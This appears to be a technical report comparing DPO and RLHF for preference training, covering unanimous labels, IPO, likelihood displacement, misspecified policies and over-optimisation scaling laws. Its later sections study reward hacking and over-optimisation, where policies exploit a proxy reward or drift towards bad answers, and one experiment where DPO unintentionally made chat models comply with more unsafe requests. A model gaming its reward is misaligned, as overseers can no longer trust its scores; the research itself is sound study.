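The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers grows. A gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.049, and a gap of 6 gives 0.002. If raters disagree about a pair, the minority labels keep the best gap finite. But if every label favours the same answer, a larger gap always lowers the loss. The optimal policy then never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

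Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they look unanimous. Azar and colleagues note that a preference held by 80% of people can easily appear as 100% in a small sample. With a single label, it always appears as 100% one way or the other. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that for such data the exact minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model. Trained models are less extreme than this minimum, which the paper attributes to early stopping and similar limits on training.

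In theory, a reward model trained on the same labels should also assign infinite gaps. In practice, developers regularise it and it underfits, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty still works. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this accidental protection by dropping the reward model.

With human raters, unlimited labels would solve the problem, because the 20% who disagree would eventually appear in the data. More labels from an AI judge may not help, because it may give the same one every time. The recent judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested nearly always repeated their verdicts, so a hundred labels for the same pair would usually be identical. This unanimity, even where people would be divided, is an inherited limit of the judge's labels. Using the judge's probability as the label, as Lee and colleagues did with their reward models, restores a finite target, but it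 helps less when the judge reasons first and ends up with a probability close to 0 or 1.

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). They trace the problem to the log-odds that RLHF and DPO maximise. On that scale, raising an answer's win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%, so the KL penalty always counts. For a single pair, the loss is

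$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's loss is zero when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises if the gap gets wider. Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer 100% of the time for every $\beta$. IPO's optimum gives it 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, 62% when $\beta$ is 1, and 51% when $\beta$ is 10.

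*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can meet IPO's fixed target exactly and still rank a pair in the wrong order. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^5 \approx 148$. If the reference model gives the rejected answer 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, the trained policy still gives it about 7 times as often. IPO also applies the same target whether a label is right or wrong, so it fixes the overconfidence that DPO draws from unanimous labels but not the bias in those labels. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems with three or four possible answers.

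### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on how likely the model makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in a model with 410 million parameters trained on HH-RLHF. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability lost by the two answers shifts to other answers, and the preference labels don't determine which ones.

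Neural networks allow this because answers share parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model to reply "No" and not "Never" to some statement. Inside the model, the words lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The way to separate "No" from "Never" is to move towards agreement, but "Yes" lies further in that direction. A shift of 2 multiplies each word's probability by $e^{2 \times \text{position}}$, before rescaling:

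| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 80% | 22.5% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 15% | 0.6% |
| "Yes" (in neither answer) | 5% | 76.9% |

"No" was 5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 39 times as likely. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so training went well by that measure. Real training also changes the words' positions, which can reduce or increase the effect.

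Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each one with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

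The researchers then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, an AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. When DPO made the rejected refusal in a pair less likely, it also made similar refusals less likely, and the models complied more often.

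This failure comes from DPO and the choice of pairs, and correct labels do not prevent it. When a reward model picked the winner in pairs of the same type, the results were similar to those from picking at random. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a wide range of models did not cause the drop. That set differed in both its answers and its labellers, but the researchers' analysis points to the answers, because the preferred answer tends to lose more probability the more alike the two answers are in the model's internal representation. A limited policy class can also cause this failure, according to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024).

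Displacement is often harmless. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that keeping the preferred answers more likely did not reliably improve quality, as scored by a reward model. Slightly lower likelihoods made the output more varied and often better. For an open-ended request, many other answers are as good as the preferred one, so it matters little which of them becomes more likely. But few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics.

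The usual remedy is to add a second loss term that keeps the preferred answer likely, as the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron did. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

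## When DPO and reward-model training diverge on the same labels

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can express any distribution over answers, so in that case removing the reward model adds no flaws beyond those in the labels. But a real language model has a fixed number of parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of many others. It also learns from a finite set of pairs. Either limitation can make the two methods diverge on identical labels.

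### Perfect labels that lower the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a small example of this. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, for an average reward of 2. The policy has a single adjustable number, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(A) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(B) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

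Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of $\theta$ can raise both A and B relative to C.

The labels are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but nearly all of the pairs compare A with C. Raters choose A in $\sigma(2-1) \approx 73\%$ of those pairs. DPO's implicit reward gap between A and C is $\beta\theta$, so matching the labels requires $\theta = 1/\beta$. This correctly makes A more likely, but it also makes B, the best answer, less likely. The table shows the calculation for $\beta = 1$.

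| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 20.5% | 48.1% | 31.4% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| Accurate reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

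The average reward falls whenever A–C pairs are more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds. Gopalan and colleagues explain why the counts matter. With unlimited labels, DPO chooses the implicit rewards $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that raters prefer $i$, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the probability implied by $r$. If the policy can express the true rewards, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. If it can't, DPO has to compromise, and it fits the most common pairs best.

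Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because its reward model can give each answer its own score. With unlimited labels, the reward model learns the right gaps between the three rewards, however rare some of the pairs are. Reinforcement learning then chooses $\theta$ to maximize the average score of the policy's own answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the scores are accurate, this can't lower the average reward below the reference model's, because $\theta = 0$ gives that same average with no penalty.

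A reward model would not be enough if it had the same restriction as the policy. Suppose it could only score A, B and C as $t$, $-t$ and 0. It would learn $t = 1$ from the A–C pairs, and reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy as DPO.

DPO introduces this flaw, which remains even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. It isn't inherited from human preference data, since the labels in the example are faultless. Replacing the raters with an AI judge would not fix it, because it comes from the developer's choice of which answers to compare.

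It is harder to say how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues point out that there are far more possible answers than parameters, so no real policy can express every set of rewards. That alone doesn't show the resulting errors are large. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, provides some indirect evidence. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer, so the loss can fit labels the policy can't express. A penalty restricts these numbers to values that wouldn't change the RLHF optimum.

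Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These results fit the theory, but the experiments did not include a policy trained with a reward model. The extra numbers in AuxDPO may also help by absorbing the effect of mistaken labels.

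### When each method wins

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true rewards | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
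| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The example with answers A, B and C belongs in the lower left cell. The upper right cell describes a developer who saves money by using a small reward model. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. In this cell, RLHF optimises against a reward model that fits the labels poorly, and DPO avoids that step. In the lower right cell, the two methods tie if the policy and the reward model have exactly the same limitations.

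Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last few layers. Another small reward model served as the gold standard, so the test was well controlled but very different from one using human preferences.

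### A wrong ranking that both methods keep

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a different argument, which does not depend on the policy being too simple. They start from a relation that holds at the RLHF optimum:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

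Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer about 20 times as often as the preferred one, a log-ratio of −3. If the reward difference is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal log-ratio is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times as often. Yang and colleagues claim that in such cases DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives, and that DPO can settle on a policy that favours the rejected answer while its loss keeps falling.

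The first claim fails if labels are unlimited and the policy is fully flexible. A reward difference of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer one answer to the other. DPO's average loss over these labels is lowest when the implicit reward gap is also 0.2, which again gives a log-ratio of −1. To make the two answers equally likely, the policy would need an implicit gap of 0.3. The loss would then be higher, because that gap implies that 57% of raters prefer the preferred answer, when only 55% do.

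The penalty keeps both methods close to the reference model, so they inherit its wrong ranking. A small enough $\beta$ corrects the ranking in both. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal log-ratio is $-3 + 4 = 1$, which favours the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favours the rejected answer at the original $\beta$, but they regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty.

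Their proof reaches a different conclusion for DPO because it assumes that every label for a pair favours the same answer. In theory, such unanimous labels are a problem for reward models too. DPO trained on them ranks the pair correctly but far too confidently.

Their concern is more convincing when training stops early. DPO makes smaller updates to a pair as its implicit reward gap grows. In the example above, the weight on the pair falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the two answers are equally likely, so this hardly matters. If the log-ratio starts at −47, the weight falls to 0.009 by that point, and training could easily stall before the ranking changes.

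Log-ratios of that size are common. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a preference dataset built from UltraFeedback. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they estimate that the optimal policy would still favour the rejected answer in 45.5% of pairs. Much of the spread may come from length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so any particular long answer is less likely than a short one, even from a model that usually writes at length. A model may therefore give a rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one even if it doesn't usually behave badly.

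Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference model by training it on the rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset. They then trained on the remaining pairs, with correct labels, using either DPO or their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO requires a larger gap in favour of each preferred answer, especially when the reference model gives both answers a low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons after correction for length, and CPO won 24% to 28%.

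The experiment shows that DPO performs poorly with a bad reference model. It can't show that a reward model would have performed better, since no policy in the comparison used one. CPO also follows the labels more closely than DPO does, and Yang and colleagues warn that CPO may amplify biases in the training data.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Policies trained with a reward model usually do better in practice than policies trained with DPO. In theory, the reward model seems to offer no advantage, because it learns from the same labels and can only lose information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the difference. It proves that the two methods have the same solutions when the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards, provided the policy can also express the best solution.

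The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised model and learned from the same labels. One group of policies used ordinary DPO. The other used online DPO, in which the current policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both groups used the DPO loss, so differences between the DPO and PPO algorithms could not affect the comparison.

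A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the results as the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human labels | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes over the labels | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
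| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved a policy that had already trained on all the human labels, without using any new ones. GPT-4o's preferences can't fully explain the improvement, because the policy also scored better on an objective that combines fit to the human labels with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations. Extra training isn't enough to explain the gap, because two passes of DPO still fell short of online DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the additional generated summaries didn't help simply by making optimisation easier. The researchers also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data by repeating the experiment with pairs that all came from the supervised model. Online DPO still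 improved the DPO policy.

They propose instead that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model sees the finished text and only has to score it. A policy has to choose each word before it knows how the answer will end, so it needs to learn the value of every unfinished answer. Shi and colleagues show what this value is at the optimum. For a partial answer $z$, it is

$$q(x,z) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

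where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model would complete $z$. Suppose an answer to the South African question begins "The president is", and that naming Ramaphosa is worth 1.5 and naming Zuma 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the opening is worth 1.36 if the reference model goes on to name Ramaphosa 80% of the time, but only 0.80 if it does so 20% of the time. The reward model can ignore this and learn a simple rule about which name is right. A DPO policy has to learn the rule and the reference model's habits together.

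If this explanation is right, reward models should lose their advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and adding online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the second, the better summary was the one that shared more words, in the same order, with a hidden human summary. A judge would have to know the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354 on this measure and online DPO scored 0.352.

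The hidden-summary result could also have arisen simply because the reward model was inaccurate, since it couldn't see the text that determined the labels. The two-word result is better evidence, but it comes from a single small model. Swamy and colleagues also report that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among the larger model's summaries, which does suggest that judging summaries is relatively simple.

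Shi and colleagues give a mathematical version of the same idea. In their example, an answer consists of two words described by $d$ features, and only $k$ of the first word's features affect its reward. Ignoring constants, the error of the best reward-learning method with $n$ labels shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many labels for the same accuracy. DPO can't benefit from the reward depending on so few features, because the value of the first word also depends on how the reference model would continue, and that can involve every feature.

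The figure of 14 relies on an idealised method of finding the relevant features. For a method that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, a bound no better than $d/n$ for a large dataset. Still, in their experiments training GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did when pairs were scarce.

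Swamy and colleagues expect reward-model training's advantage over DPO to vanish with unlimited data, because it comes from needing fewer labels. By this report's definition, then, DPO's disadvantage is not an inherited limit. It may still last with any realistic amount of data. In the first version of their study, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the share of the dataset used for training.

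Learning a simple rule quickly is useful only if the rule is right. If raters favour long answers, a reward model could learn the simple rule "longer is better" from fewer labels than a policy would need.

### Scoring unfamiliar answers

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward scores any answer. Researchers can therefore test directly whether it has learned people's preferences as well as an ordinary reward model has.

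Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of scoring summaries, all trained from the same starting model on the same labels. The first was an ordinary reward model, which takes the whole summary and outputs a number. The second added up the log-probabilities that a policy gave to each word. The third was DPO's implicit reward, which also adds up log-probabilities but measures each one relative to the reference model's. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. Scoring word by word reduced accuracy somewhat, and including the reference model reduced it further.

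They then used each scorer to pick the best of several new summaries written by a policy. As the number of summaries grew, the three scorers ranked in the same order as before. The implicit reward was still useful, since using it to choose among a DPO policy's own summaries improved the win rate.

Lin, Seto and colleagues also found in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an ordinary reward model to data unlike the training pairs (cited by Swamy and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues). More recently, Razin and colleagues compared the two using Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and again found that DPO learned the reward less well (cited by Shi and colleagues).

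Swamy and colleagues found some of this weakness even on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training pairs, so a change of data can't be its only cause. Ordinary reward models also make serious errors on unfamiliar answers, and work on over-optimisation shows that reinforcement learning can exploit those errors.

### Answers that the pairs leave out

The ability to score new answers matters because no dataset covers everything a model might write. Suppose every pair for the South African question compares "Jacob Zuma" with "I don't know". DPO then learns nothing about Ramaphosa. In RLHF, the policy may write "Cyril Ramaphosa" during training, and the reward model will score it. No rater has compared that answer with anything, so the reward model extrapolates the score from other prompts. If the score is right, the policy improves in a way that DPO could not match; otherwise, it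 learns the reward model's mistake.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze DPO in the simplest case, where updating one answer does not affect the others. A training step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins fewer. DPO doesn't update an answer that appears in no pair.

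Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO needs data with much broader coverage than RLHF does, because RLHF applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy writes. They also tried adding a KL penalty on the policy's own answers to DPO, but according to Swamy and colleagues, this did not fully close the gap. Even broad coverage isn't sufficient for DPO. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model gives all three answers equally often, and DPO still goes wrong because of the lopsided counts.

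The obvious remedy is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model during training. Developers can generate new pairs from the current policy, have people, an AI judge or a reward model label them, and run DPO again. Kim and colleagues argue that this helps partly because later pairs contain better answers, which give a stronger training signal. New labels from people or an AI judge also add information. Labels from a reward model trained on the original pairs add none, but they can still help the policy use the information in those pairs.

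On-policy data can't remove every difference between the two methods. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with a suitable sampling scheme comes close to the RLHF objective, although the approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly. If the policy can't represent the optimal policy, in some cases online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO even with this scheme, and worse than RLHF with an accurate reward model. But when the policy and the reward model have the same limitations, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

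### Head-to-head results and the case for DPO

Early comparisons gave conflicting results, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reward model explains much of the conflict. DPO beat PPO in the original 2023 experiments, but the reward model was probably weak, because it started from a version of GPT-2 and trained for only three passes over the data. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that RLHF was stronger than DPO on safety and programming tasks when the reward signal was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO if it had a good reward model. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and datasets have changed a great deal.

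The summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are more recent and better controlled. Starting from the supervised model, online DPO beat ordinary DPO by 6.4 percentage points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. But ordinary DPO had gained 23.5 and 24.4 points over supervised fine-tuning, about four fifths of the total improvement, without a reward model. A second pass over the same labels brought the smaller model to 87%. The researchers tuned DPO with unusual care, and it scored much higher than in earlier work, so poor tuning may partly explain its weak results in other comparisons.

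DPO got these gains with much less computation. For 10,000 prompts, the online method has to generate and score 250,000 summaries before the policy learns from them. A developer could use the savings to collect better data, such as comparisons that cover more kinds of answers or occur in more balanced numbers. In the three-answer example, balancing the counts raised DPO's average reward from 1.85 to 2.17, more than half of the way to RLHF's 2.42.

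DPO also does well on general instructions when it starts from a capable model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs, and DPO raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1%. The best of the nine other methods they tried reached 26.6%. The gap was wider on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, where DPO scored 28.9% and the best method scored 32.6%. None of these methods used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how DPO compares with RLHF.

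The choice therefore depends largely on the reward model a developer could build. If it would be accurate and there is enough computation to generate new answers, RLHF or online DPO usually produces a better model from the same labels. If the reward model would be small or badly trained, DPO needs less computation and may also be more accurate.

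## Over-optimisation when there is no separate reward model

As DPO moves a policy away from the reference model, the quality of the policy's answers often rises, peaks and then falls, much as it does in RLHF. This happens even though DPO has no separate reward model whose errors training could exploit.

### The original finding in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. They needed more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold standard scored the policies'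 answers.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold standard's score rose and then fell. For PPO, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score since training began, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. By $d \approx 12.2$, the policy is no better than before training. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their policies' gold scores peaked higher and at a larger $d$.

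The researchers also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gain followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$. They chose this formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gain at $n = 60{,}000$.

Two other results from Gao and colleagues matter for DPO. Proxy reward models trained on more comparisons led to less over-optimisation. A stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

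The gold standard both labelled the pairs and graded the results, so the labels were correct by definition. The curve therefore falls only because the proxy made errors in learning from the labels. These errors are not an inherited limit, because enough labels would remove them from a flexible proxy. Any bias in real human labels would add to the problem.

### The same curve without a reward model

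*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC resembles the other two, but its loss is zero whenever the gap between the implicit rewards is at or above a target.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size, and trained for one pass over the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 256 held-out posts. With so few posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A single dip could therefore be noise, but the pattern appeared across many runs.

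For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ was small, which allows the policy to move far from the reference model, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after about a quarter of the pass through the data. Training on the remaining three quarters increased the KL divergence further and made their summaries worse.

IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and its largest model showed little or none. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss doesn't reward widening gaps indefinitely. SLiC may have done worse than IPO because it only stops widening a gap at the target, whereas IPO also narrows any gap that exceeds it.

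The smallest DPO models moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the performance of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the size of the reward model mattered much more. The two results are compatible because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so enlarging the policy enlarges the reward model too.

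Gao's formula for PPO also fitted these curves when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold score, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show that Gao's formula is the right one.

The usual training metrics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, both the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had almost no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Accuracy and win rate can differ because accuracy depends on how the policy ranks existing answers, while the win rate depends on the answers it writes.

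People labelled the training pairs in this study, but GPT-4 judged the trained policies' outputs. If the labellers liked something that GPT-4 disliked, a policy's win rate could fall because it had learned the labels correctly. That would be a disagreement between the labellers and GPT-4, not over-optimisation. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because larger models fit the labels better and so should have declined more, but they declined less. The researchers found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, but GPT-4 was the judge there too.

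### How unseen answers gain probability

DPO never scores a new answer during training, so it can't reward one by mistake as RLHF can. But its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so both probabilities can fall while the probability of an answer that appears in no pair rises.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that if two raters disagree about a pair, a policy can reach the exact minimum of the loss while almost always giving a third answer that nobody has compared. Real datasets leave much more freedom. A set of 92,000 pairs puts at most 92,000 conditions on the policy, but a model that can choose from 50,000 word pieces at each step has about $10^{94}$ possible 20-piece summaries for a single post.

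Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem to test whether training finds the bad solutions that exist in principle. A small neural network made three choices in a row, each from three options, giving 27 possible paths. They first trained it to imitate three of these paths, then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to a few paths outside the preference data, at all three values of $\beta$ tested. Repeating the DPO run gave different probabilities, as one would expect if many solutions fit the pair equally well. Using only one pair is an extreme case, chosen to exaggerate the effect.

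In a language model, the shared parameters determine which unseen answers gain probability. This shift can be harmful, as when likelihood displacement turned refusals into compliance, but some movement towards unseen answers is necessary for improvement. Rafailov and colleagues found that as the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely, win rates first rose and then fell.

They also suggest why a small $\beta$ might worsen over-optimisation. A DPO policy has to learn the value of every unfinished answer, and errors in valuing the possible continuations affect that value. Suppose an opening has three continuations that are equally likely under the reference model and all worth 0, but the policy mistakenly values them at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. By the earlier formula for partial answers, the opening is then worth 0.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.39 when $\beta$ is 0.1. As $\beta$ shrinks, the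 result approaches the highest of the three estimates, which here is an error. They did not test this explanation separately, and the curves alone can't confirm it because a small $\beta$ also permits larger changes to the policy.

A reward model is as unconstrained as a DPO policy on answers that nobody has compared, and reinforcement learning searches for the answers that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues note that "reward hacking" is not well defined for methods like DPO, because there is no separate reward to exploit. Without a reward model, training no longer searches for that model's mistakes, but the policy can still drift towards bad answers.

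### Length as an example

Excess length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to measure. Gao and colleagues describe how it can arise in RLHF. If longer answers are always better within the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that raters compared. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT.

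DPO can have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO amplified the preference for long answers in its training data. The models' answers kept getting longer throughout training but stopped improving after a certain point.

Rafailov and colleagues collected answers from each trained model and measured how much more likely each answer was under that model than under the reference model. They then tested how well an answer's length predicted this difference. Length predicted it much better for the 1-billion-parameter models than for the larger ones, and better when the trained model had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that models rely on simple features such as length when they have little capacity or are kept close to the reference model.

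Longer answers tend to score higher whatever the policy has learned, because the measure adds up a contribution from every word, and these contributions are positive on average for the policy's own answers. This explains some of the relationship, but it doesn't readily explain the difference between model sizes.

The result also suggests that length is not the main cause of the later decline, because length mattered most when the KL divergence was small, and quality fell when it was large. Rafailov and colleagues tested this directly by adding Park's length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected policy won more comparisons once they accounted for length, but its quality still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Over part of the range it did worse than ordinary DPO, and the researchers suspect that the correction may have made over-optimisation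 worse. Correcting for length therefore removes one visible symptom, but the policy can still drift in other ways.

### Tests on larger models

Shi, Land and colleagues later found similar curves in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared the quality of the models' answers with how likely the models made the preferred answers in the data. A parabola fitted the relationship better than a straight line, with an error about a quarter lower for both models. In the smaller model, very wide gaps between preferred and rejected answers began to hurt DPO and IPO after about 1,000 training steps, or half a pass over the data.

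Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained four models on UltraFeedback, two with 7 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 34 billion, and had Llama-3-70B compare each trained model with its starting point. In every case, DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped considerably.

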